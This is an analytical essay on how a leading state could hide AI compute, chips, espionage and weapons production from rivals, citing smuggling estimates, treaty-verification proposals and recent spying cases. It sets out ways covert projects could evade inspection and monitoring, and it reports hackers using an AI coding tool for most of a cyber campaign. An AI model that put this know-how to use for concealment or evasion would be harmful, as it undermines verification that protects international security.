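Outsiders often don't know who is using the computers, even at the best-documented sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's power, chips and estimated cost, but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A site's owner may not be its user. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival AI company, as its user. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* adds that one site may run many jobs at once or serve several users.

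A company with a site the size of Colossus 2 could move a tenth of the site's chips, about 111,000 H100e, from customers to a secret project. SemiAnalysis calculates that 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations of useful training in 100 days. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶. The company could therefore exceed that run in about three months without buying chips or building anything, and the site's substation and fans would look the same as before.

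Thermal imaging might show when a data center switches from serving customers to training a model. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, an advertisement from a thermal imaging vendor, claims that a data center's heat shifts with its workload. Customers presumably ask fewer questions at night, while a training run continues around the clock, so the site's temperature might be steadier during training. But AI companies train ordinary models too, and a rival could not tell from the heat which kind of training was under way.

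The company might not even have to take chips from other users. If the secret project raised a site's average power use from 70% to 80% of capacity, the average would still be within the range that Epoch considers typical. The extra work would be very roughly what a tenth of the site's chips could do. The project could run when customers were least active and pause when they returned.

A larger diversion would be harder to hide from customers. They might get slower answers, lower usage limits or higher prices, and the company might delay a product even though it appeared to have plenty of chips. A cloud provider that took back rented computers would have to break contracts or invent a reason, and the customers could complain, sue or go to a competitor. Revenue might fall while spending on electricity stayed the same. A rival intelligence service could look for slowdowns itself by buying access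 and timing the responses.

Each of these signs has common innocent causes. AI services also slow down when a new model is popular or a data center fails, and companies delay products for many reasons. A rival could infer almost nothing from one bad week. It would have more reason for suspicion if several large customers lost capacity at once, the company had no new product that could account for the loss, and the company's data centers kept running at full power.

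Insiders would have better evidence than satellite images, permits or power records provide. The engineers who assign jobs to chips would notice losing access to a large block of computers, even if they didn't know why. When one company owns the site and another uses it, the owner could not take back many chips without the user noticing, but the user might be able to give its chips a new task without the owner finding out.

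A government could gain the most computing power by taking over every company's chips at once. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if nobody built anything new. The takeover would also cut off millions of customers within hours, so rivals would know immediately that something had happened. They would have only until the government finished its task, perhaps a few weeks, to work out what it was doing and decide how to respond.

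## Estimates of how many AI chips a state could hide

A leader that didn't want to take chips away from customers could try to build a stock that rivals had never counted. Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can be diverted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into the country by the end of 2025 (a 90% interval), with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, or roughly what xAI had at the time.

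### Counting smuggled chips

The researchers estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. First, they added up twelve cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips had allegedly been diverted or gone missing, for a total of about 282,000 H100e. They reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sold, from about 200 to 12,000 a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. The published estimate combines the two.

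The least certain number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. If 130,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a discovery rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published estimates in the same range. However, ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed the think tank's method of counting vendors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

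Half of the alleged total comes from one case. American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company had no room to store or use so many machines. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. No court had ruled on these allegations when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. A much smaller case against Hao Global ended in a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

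Missing chips may also have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China.

None of this shows that a single covert project could collect 660,000 H100e. The smuggled chips went through dozens of vendors to many buyers. Selling them is legal inside China, so vendors look for customers fairly openly and reporters can find them. A state buying for itself would not need to advertise, and the researchers admit that journalists find it harder to learn about schemes buyers run internally. Discovery can also come late, as in the Supermicro case. The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, but any chips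 that had already reached China could have been running all that time.

### What could escape a determined count

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, considers a harder case, in which an opponent is trying to find every chip. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into data centers that both sides can inspect. Either side might cheat by setting chips aside before the deal begins.

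The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort of this kind, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million, although one author added that this was before accounting for detection. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000.

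The low percentages depend on good records. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario himself, says that most chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and that inspectors could find most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. He puts the share they could find at 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox say in a podcast summary that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. A state could not use ordinary computers instead, according to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, because training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to link up in secret.

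Actual smugglers have obtained a larger share of the world's chips than this. If 660,000 H100e was 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million, and even the bottom of Epoch's range is 1.3% of that. But the smugglers had two years or more and faced weaker enforcement than Plan A assumes. They also left a lot of evidence, which made it possible to estimate their trade. A hidden stock also matters less as the industry grows, and 660,000 H100e would be only a third of a percent of the stock in the scenario's 2029.

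The supplement states that its team remains substantially uncertain about the estimate and that members had different intuitions about covert projects. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because an intelligence service could strongly suspect a diversion that falls within the range.

### How long a hidden project would take

According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader of the scenario calculated that the Chinese covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The deal takes effect in 2030 and an open race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, so the reader was baffled that one year's work should take more than ten. An author replied that computing power is a key driver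 of progress, and that the covert project would have 500,000 H100e, compared with the roughly half of the world's 200 million that were going to AI research and development.

A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's own model, shows what this answer depends on. Let W be the computing that the project still needs, S its hidden stock, and h the number of years in which better algorithms halve the computing required. The time to finish is then

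T = h × log₂(1 + 0.693 × W ÷ (S × h))

Suppose W is what 100 million H100e could do in a year. The last column of the table assumes instead a single discovery at the start that makes the algorithms a hundred times as efficient, with no progress afterwards.

| Hidden stock, H100e | No progress in algorithms | Requirement halves every two years | Requirement halves every year | One hundredfold improvement |
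|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (0.1%) | 500 years | 15 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 500,000 (0.25%) | 200 years | 12 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 1,500,000 (0.75%) | 67 years | 9 years | 6 years | 8 months |
| 2,800,000 (1.4%) | 36 years | 7 years | 5 years | 4 months |

The wait could plausibly exceed a decade if algorithms improve slowly. In the two-year column, having fourteen times as many chips only halves the wait. A large enough discovery would matter far more than the exact number of chips.

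Critics of the scenario focus on the possibility of better algorithms. Several think somebody will find a much more efficient way for machines to learn, after which modest hardware would be enough. One reader compared the hidden chips with human brains. By a rough and disputed estimate, a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, no more than a single H100, so 1.5 million H100e would have the raw computing power of at least 1.5 million brains. An algorithm as efficient as the brain's would make the project dangerous at once.

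Plan A might help a covert project find such an algorithm, because it requires companies to publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company in 2031 gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. The scenario calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The American and Chinese presidents agree to ban the technique, but a covert project could still use what it had read.

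Under the proposal, AI would progress mainly through more computing power, because ideas spread to covert projects and chips don't. Regulators would discourage research into new methods, especially those that anyone could copy from a paper. Methods that need an enormous computer or a large library of training exercises are harder to copy. One commenter estimated that about 90% of past progress depended on scale. If so, published research would help a small project much less. But that estimate covers only the methods used so far, and critics are worried about a new one.

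Other readers thought the group was too worried about covert projects. One estimated that, in a world that had also dismantled its chip industry, spies would have an over 70% chance of exposing such a project, and expected bombing to follow. The same reader pointed out that AI chips probably break after about five years. According to the two-year column of the table, a project with 500,000 H100e would have done only about 7% of its work by then, so it would also need a secret supply of new chips.

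A long wait also increases the risk that someone on the project will spy or defect. A team of 300 working for twelve years would put in 3,600 person-years. At the rate of spying at Los Alamos, it would have about a 3% chance of finishing without a spy. At the rate of defection among the Biopreparat employees who may have known what they were doing, it would have a 93% chance of finishing without a defector. So an estimate of the time a project needs is little help in judging whether it can stay secret unless one also knows how loyal its people are and how hard rivals are trying to recruit them.

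### Which checks need an agreement

Under a treaty, inspectors would have to verify that declared data centers were being used as their owners claimed and that nobody had undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods for doing this by how much the suspected state has to cooperate. Satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no access. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the state's permission, and chips that report their own location or use need hardware rules. Other proposals combine chip security features, separate monitoring devices and staff interviews in largely independent layers, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

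Plan A relies heavily on records to which the United States and China would have very unequal access without a deal. The American government can demand sales records from Nvidia, and it has been requiring chip makers to find out more about their buyers. Alexander reports that rules of January 2026, part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, require chip makers to check the identity of their customers and of their customers' customers. These records could help Washington look for a hidden Chinese stock, but a Chinese intelligence service looking for a hidden American stock would have to steal them from the United States. Washington would know much less about chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

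Data from other suppliers might fill some of the gap. A site for hundreds of thousands of chips needs transformers, cooling units and networking equipment, some of which cross borders and leave customs records. But a leader could buy much of this equipment at home, or order it for a known data center and send it elsewhere, and a rival would have no right to check where it went.

Rivals can analyze a state's power use without its permission, but they may miss chips spread across small sites. The servers for 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, and hardware as efficient as that in Colossus 2 would need roughly 420 megawatts for the same performance. A state could divide those 420 megawatts among about forty sites of about ten megawatts each, near the lower limit of what satellites can detect, but this would involve many more owners, builders and technicians who might talk.

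Inspections would depend entirely on consent, and they can fail even when a buyer has accepted them. One broker in the Chinese gray market arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the broker's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. Whistleblowers can come forward without an agreement, though a treaty could give them a safe place to report and reason to think someone would act.

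A treaty would also change what counts as evidence of cheating. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require owners to place any cluster of more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. A larger cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was used for. Without such a rule, an unlisted data center isn't evidence of cheating. The public dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing systems. Even an intelligence service that knew the total number of chips to within 10% couldn't notice that 1% were missing.

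### Hidden chips and a leader's open ones

These estimates describe a state that secretly keeps a small stock of chips in violation of a treaty that restrains everyone else. Suppose instead that a leading state considering a decisive act openly controls a quarter of the scenario's 200 million H100e, or 50 million. A hidden stock of 500,000 would increase its computing power by 1%. It could get the same amount for a secret project by diverting 1% of the chips at its known sites.

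The hidden stock looks even less useful for a state that is behind. With 500,000 H100e against the leader's 50 million, it would have a hundredth of the computing power, and without a treaty the leader would not stop advancing for twelve years while it caught up. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a proposal to dismantle the chip industry, similarly argues that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where everyone has plenty of computing power, but might give more in a world that had given up most of its computing power.

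One critic pointed out that a covert project could use hidden chips to develop a smarter AI, then seize a few percent of the large known clusters and run the AI there, using existing robots and factories. It would then need only enough hidden chips for the research. A leader that already ran such clusters wouldn't have to seize anything, and rivals might see no change until it moved the new AI onto them.

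A leader might still want some hidden chips, to keep the work away from most of its own employees or as a reserve in case rivals sabotaged the known sites. It could accumulate them over many years, since no agreement would set a date for counting chips. But hidden chips would be harder to explain than chips at known sites, because a rival that found half a million of them in unmarked buildings would ask why they had been hidden.

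The AI Futures Project estimated how much China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, which a government might want before accusing another of breaking a treaty. A government that feared a decisive act might not wait for that much proof, so the amount a leader could hide without provoking a response may be well below 1.4%.

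## Spying on AI companies and chip makers

A leader that did all its work at known data centers would have no chips to hide, but it would still have secrets. These would include the weights of its AI models (the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run them), its code, its test results and its managers' discussions about using the models. Spies and hackers can look for these on company computers, in meeting rooms and among employees. The public record of such spying is short, and courts have confirmed less of it than headlines suggested.

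### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his indictment in 2024, alleges that he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year. About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China, where he helped the company raise money, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for training large AI models. In one document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

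At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that help them exchange data, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list does not include any model weights. A rival could have used the files to build better data centers but would have learned little from them about what Google's AI could do.

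The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Google detected unauthorized uploads in December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first one. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work. He resigned a week later, having booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Security footage then showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

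In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of such evidence but let the trade secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the charged thefts.

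The judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The surviving verdict concerns theft for a business. Chinese intelligence might have obtained the files from that business, but the case doesn't show that it did.

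### A recorder behind a television

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, had probably planted it, and told the FBI. Federal authorities arrested him on October 9. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that he, his wife and their baby were booked on one-way flights to Saudi Arabia three days after his arrest. His lawyers said that immigration rules required his wife to leave, and that he was about to start parental leave.

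Prosecutors have charged the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

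The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* covers the prosecutors' next filing, on November 23. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. An earlier filing mentioned a member of the royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

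The day after that filing, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now". Prosecutors promptly asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to argue this on December 3. His trial is due to start in January 2027, though the defense plans to seek a delay.

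The recorder's location makes the case relevant to a decisive act. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, executives used the room to discuss research, product plans, strategy and partnerships. If the leader's managers talked in such a room about why they wanted a system, or when they would use it, a recording could reveal things that were not in Ding's 2,000 pages. The same report cites the Justice Department as saying that someone installed the device around September 28 and staff found it two days later, though KQED describes footage of Alfozan planting a device on October 5. If the dates of the device and of the audio files are both right, someone recorded conversations at OpenAI for weeks before anyone noticed.

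### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in mid-November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider that authorities are investigating over possible chip smuggling. American officials suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence. According to Mint, officials in Singapore suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited her after she became close to Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules. Reporters have not been able to reach Alice Huang. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, says no one has offered solid evidence either way.

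Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23 after President Trump intervened. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was spy* (2026) covers his prepared statement to House members on December 1, in which he said that he did not believe his affair partner was a spy, that he did not think he had ever given her confidential information, and that the government had never warned him about her. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee much the same in public, and admitted that he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or to the government. His lawyers had advised him that he didn't need to disclose it on his security clearance form, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal* (2026).

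Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified between those two appearances. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Jensen Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter said he was not in charge of it. This contradiction is relevant to how well Nvidia policed its sales, but not to whether Alice Huang was a spy.

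Even if the suspicion is correct, the public has no evidence of what she learned. Inkster thinks Chinese intelligence would have wanted access to Jensen Huang because of his closeness to Trump and his influence on export policy. The head of a chip company could presumably also find out how many chips each large customer had ordered and when they would arrive. Those details would be a much better guide to the scale of an AI program than counting fans in satellite images. Spies would learn little from them about capability, and nothing about a secret project that took chips from existing customers.

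A House committee has separately complained that Nvidia for years shared its California campus with Futurewei, an affiliate of the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate*. The committee did not directly accuse Futurewei of stealing anything from Nvidia, and its complaint establishes only that sharing a campus may have given Futurewei opportunities to do so.

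### Copying a model by asking it questions

Some of the loudest complaints against Chinese AI firms concern distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model picks up some of the rival's abilities, and its developer doesn't need a spy, a break-in or access to the rival model's weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese firms had prompted its Claude models more than 16 million times for this purpose. In April the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract information from American models. China has long denied accusations of espionage and says it is the victim of aggressive American spying.

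Distilling a model can also show a rival what the model can do, since 16 million answers amount to a very thorough test. But the rival would need an insider or a hacker to learn about a system that the leader kept off the market.

The line between distillation and theft of the weights is somewhat blurred. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, an American research institute, says in the same article that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet without risking a leak of its weights. AI developers have nothing comparable to cryptographers' decades of experience with computers that can use a secret key millions of times without exposing it.

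### How well the companies are defended

A RAND report by Nevo and colleagues sorts protection of model weights into five security levels. Level 1 stops amateur hackers and untargeted attacks by more skilled ones. Each higher level must withstand attackers with more skill, focus and money. Level 5 has to stop the most capable states, whose cyber-espionage organizations may have more than a thousand people each. They can spend years on one target, and can simultaneously hack it, recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, and measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the models inside. A project needs Level 5 only if it is important enough that it must withstand even a top-priority operation by such a state, as preparations for a decisive act surely would be.

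Level 5's strictest rules would affect only small groups within an AI company, because, as Nevo points out, most people there do not need direct access to the full weights. The weights can run to terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. Limiting how fast data can leave the building helps, since two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second but about six months at one megabit per second. A memo about the system's purpose might be smaller than a photograph, so the limit would do much less to protect it.

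Existing defenses are probably well below Level 5. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying data centers and visited one with former special forces soldiers. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they concluded that neither the data centers nor the AI companies could stop a capable state from stealing weights. They had heard of one attack on a top American company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. A former OpenAI researcher told them of two weaknesses, one of which the company had left unfixed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated". The public version of the report omits the details of the attacks, so outsiders can't check them. The Harrises also wrote that security had improved somewhat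 in the previous year.

The Gladstone report also suggests a warning sign that the United States could watch for. China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that American data centers need. If deliveries slowed for no clear reason, the report says, China might be quietly diverting parts to its own sites. However, many of these parts already had waiting lists of several years, so analysts would struggle to tell a diversion from an ordinary shortage.

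NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon told a podcast host he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside the two companies. Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. He argues that AI companies do little vetting compared with defense contractors. The 90% figure is his personal estimate, and the report names no spy or incident to support it.

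Earlier programs give some sense of what Coxon's estimate requires. For a company with 5,000 employees to have a 90% chance that at least one becomes a spy within a year, the rate would have to be about one spy per 2,200 person-years, a little under half the rate at Los Alamos. At the rate of known defection from Biopreparat, the chance would be only about 1%. Coxon could well be right if AI companies are about as exposed as Los Alamos was, but nobody has shown that Chinese intelligence has as many sympathizers in San Francisco as Soviet intelligence had at Los Alamos.

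### What a spy could learn about a decisive act

A rival that stole the weights and had enough suitable chips could run and test the system. These tests would provide the best evidence of its capability, but they would go out of date as soon as the developer trained a better version. The rival would also need to know how to get the most out of the model, for example by giving it the right tools. Stolen test results would save the rival much of that work. Records of which chips ran which jobs could expose a secret project at a known data center.

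Code and training data might also contain hints about the system's purpose. If developers had trained the system on copies of a particular country's military networks, that country would have good reason to worry. But a government might want such training for defense, or as part of one of the many contingency plans that armed forces make and never use. Far fewer people would know about the decision to act than about the system.

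The table shows how much this matters for a company of 5,000 people, 300 of whom work on the system and 20 of whom know what it is for. The group sizes are illustrative, and the first rate is the estimate of one spy per thousand person-years at Los Alamos.

| Group | What its members know | At least one spy in two years, Los Alamos rate | At a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 employees | That the company has a large AI program | Over 99% | 63% |
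| 300 developers | What the system can do | 45% | 6% |
| 20 decision-makers | Its purpose and, if they have set one, the date | 4% | 0.4% |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because spies don't pick their targets at random. A foreign service that suspected a plan would concentrate on those twenty people and on anyone who could get near them. According to a report in Mint, OpenAI's employee training already includes a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground while both are there with their children. The company also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. An engineer outside the inner group might also be able to plant a recorder in that group's meeting room.

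People spy for different reasons. Fuchs and Hall volunteered out of conviction. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, received hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fear of the decisive act could also lead people to spy.

### Vetting and sudden moves of staff

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners, like those in aerospace and defense. These measures would be hard to introduce quietly. A standard US government check can take months or even years, and investigators may interview an applicant's friends, relatives and acquaintances. By one count that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Strict rules could therefore force out many people who already knew part of the secret, and some of them might join a Chinese competitor.

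Ordinary turnover is also a problem. AI researchers often move between companies, and several companies have gone to court over files that departing employees allegedly took. If 15% of the 300 developers left each year, 45 people a year would take what they knew elsewhere. The leader could try to prevent this by moving the developers to a closed site. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, expects that many would refuse, and that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Those who agreed would drop out of public view, the kind of silence that alerted Flyorov in 1942.

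Suppose a rival puts the chance that the leader is preparing a decisive act at 5%, and then forty well-known researchers disappear into closed work. If the rival thinks this is five times as likely when such preparations are under way, its estimate should rise to about 21%. That would justify a closer look, but hardly an attack. The rival would also want to know who the researchers were. A group of chip designers suggests a new chip, but a group that combined AI researchers with military hackers and experts on the rival's own command systems would be much harder to explain.

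Recent scandals have made tighter security a weaker sign of secret preparations, because every company now has a public reason for it. In November, Nvidia set up a committee on national security and export compliance and created three senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence. A leader in AI could move its best researchers to a guarded building and present this as the same kind of reform.

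### Cases that never become public

Every case here became public because somebody noticed or suspected something. Randy Watt, whose firm conducts security assessments for companies, said after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He has a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody has the data to support any such ratio. But undetected spies aren't indicted, so the public cases probably understate how much rivals know.

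Spies can collect some information without breaking into a company. In September 2026, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned that a Chinese research institute was funding British academic work on AI and passing it to China's main spy agency. It said that more than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it. Hacking may also come to require less human work. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it detected hackers using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic could notice the hackers because they were using its product, and it would not have had this view of their activity if they had run a model on their own computers.

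Very little is public about American spying on Chinese AI laboratories. The known cases mostly concern suspected theft from the United States, because American prosecutors publish indictments and Congress questions executives on television. The FBI has said that Chinese hackers outnumber its cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, but this can mislead as a comparison of the two countries because it leaves out the National Security Agency and the other American agencies that collect intelligence abroad. If a Chinese company led in AI, outsiders would have almost no public cases to judge how well it could hide its plans from the American government.

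## Building weapons and robots in quantity without being noticed

A plan that calls for 100,000 weapons can be exposed by traces in factories, warehouses and launch sites, as well as by a recorder in a conference room. Some decisive acts would avoid this problem, since software could attack rival data centers from computers that the leader already owns. But a nuclear-armed rival could respond with missiles, and to rule this out, the leader would have to destroy the missiles before launch or shoot them down. That would take a great deal of hardware, because the missiles sit in silos, on trucks and in submarines.

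Pimpale (2026), in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, works out what hardware might be needed for a counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China has a clear lead and its AI does most engineering work but need not be superintelligent. The attacker would have to delay the other side's decision to launch, find its submarines, and intercept whatever survived.

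Missile interception needs the largest numbers. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. Pimpale would add about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, roughly ten times the number of Starlink satellites. It takes so many because each one can only reach missiles launched nearby. If 10,000 are needed to guarantee that one is in range of any given launch, then stopping ten missiles fired quickly from the same submarine takes 100,000.

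Pimpale estimates the cost at about $20 billion, half for launches and half for the interceptors, assuming that AI and reusable rockets greatly reduce prices. At today's launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram and the interceptor price implied by a 1988 estimate, the total would be between $250 billion and $310 billion. The United States could afford either sum over several years, but the larger one would be much harder to hide in a budget.

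Building a working force is estimated to take two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a secret has a 27% chance of lasting two years but only a 4% chance of lasting five. Discovery would also undo some of the preparation. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would scatter the launchers if they saw the attack coming. Pimpale therefore considers building openly instead and hoping that the rival gives in without a fight. Spies could do less damage to an open program, but the rival would have years to prepare countermeasures.

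### How fast factories could multiply

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls it an "industrial explosion" when robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide this growth into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and factories can copy themselves without human labor, which makes them "autonomous replicators". The third is atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. They also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

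Nobody knows how fast the second phase would go. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that output could double every week, and the limits that natural resources might set.

In the first phase, a leader would still need many workers, though an AI that gave each one instructions for a single task could keep them less informed than General Groves kept workers on the Manhattan Project. In the second phase, the leader would need few. The Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots around the clock, without lights or heating, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). A foreign intelligence service can't recruit robots as informants. But assembly is only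 the last step, and somebody still has to supply the steel, magnets and chips.

Suppose a leader hid a small factory that used one megawatt and could copy itself completely. After ten doublings, it would have about a thousand times its original capacity and, if its energy use per unit of output stayed the same, would need about a gigawatt, as much as the largest AI data centers. At one doubling a year, this would take ten years, and the site would be large enough for rivals to notice for several of them. At one doubling a week, it would take ten weeks, and a satellite photograph four weeks old would show only a sixteenth of the factory's current capacity. With yearly doubling, a photograph six months old would still show about 70% of it. Speed could therefore do more for secrecy than camouflage, but only if growth was far faster than Binder's estimate.

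### From the first order to the first test

Orders for equipment would probably come first. A new factory needs machine tools to cut and shape metal parts, and makers of the best ones can take months to deliver. The products need motors, magnets and batteries. For example, a million humanoid robots, each with 30 motors and a two-kilowatt-hour battery, would need 30 million motors and two gigawatt-hours of batteries. The batteries would hardly stand out, since they hold about as much energy as those in 33,000 electric cars. Thirty million small, precise motors would be a much larger share of their market, and the suppliers would want to know who was buying.

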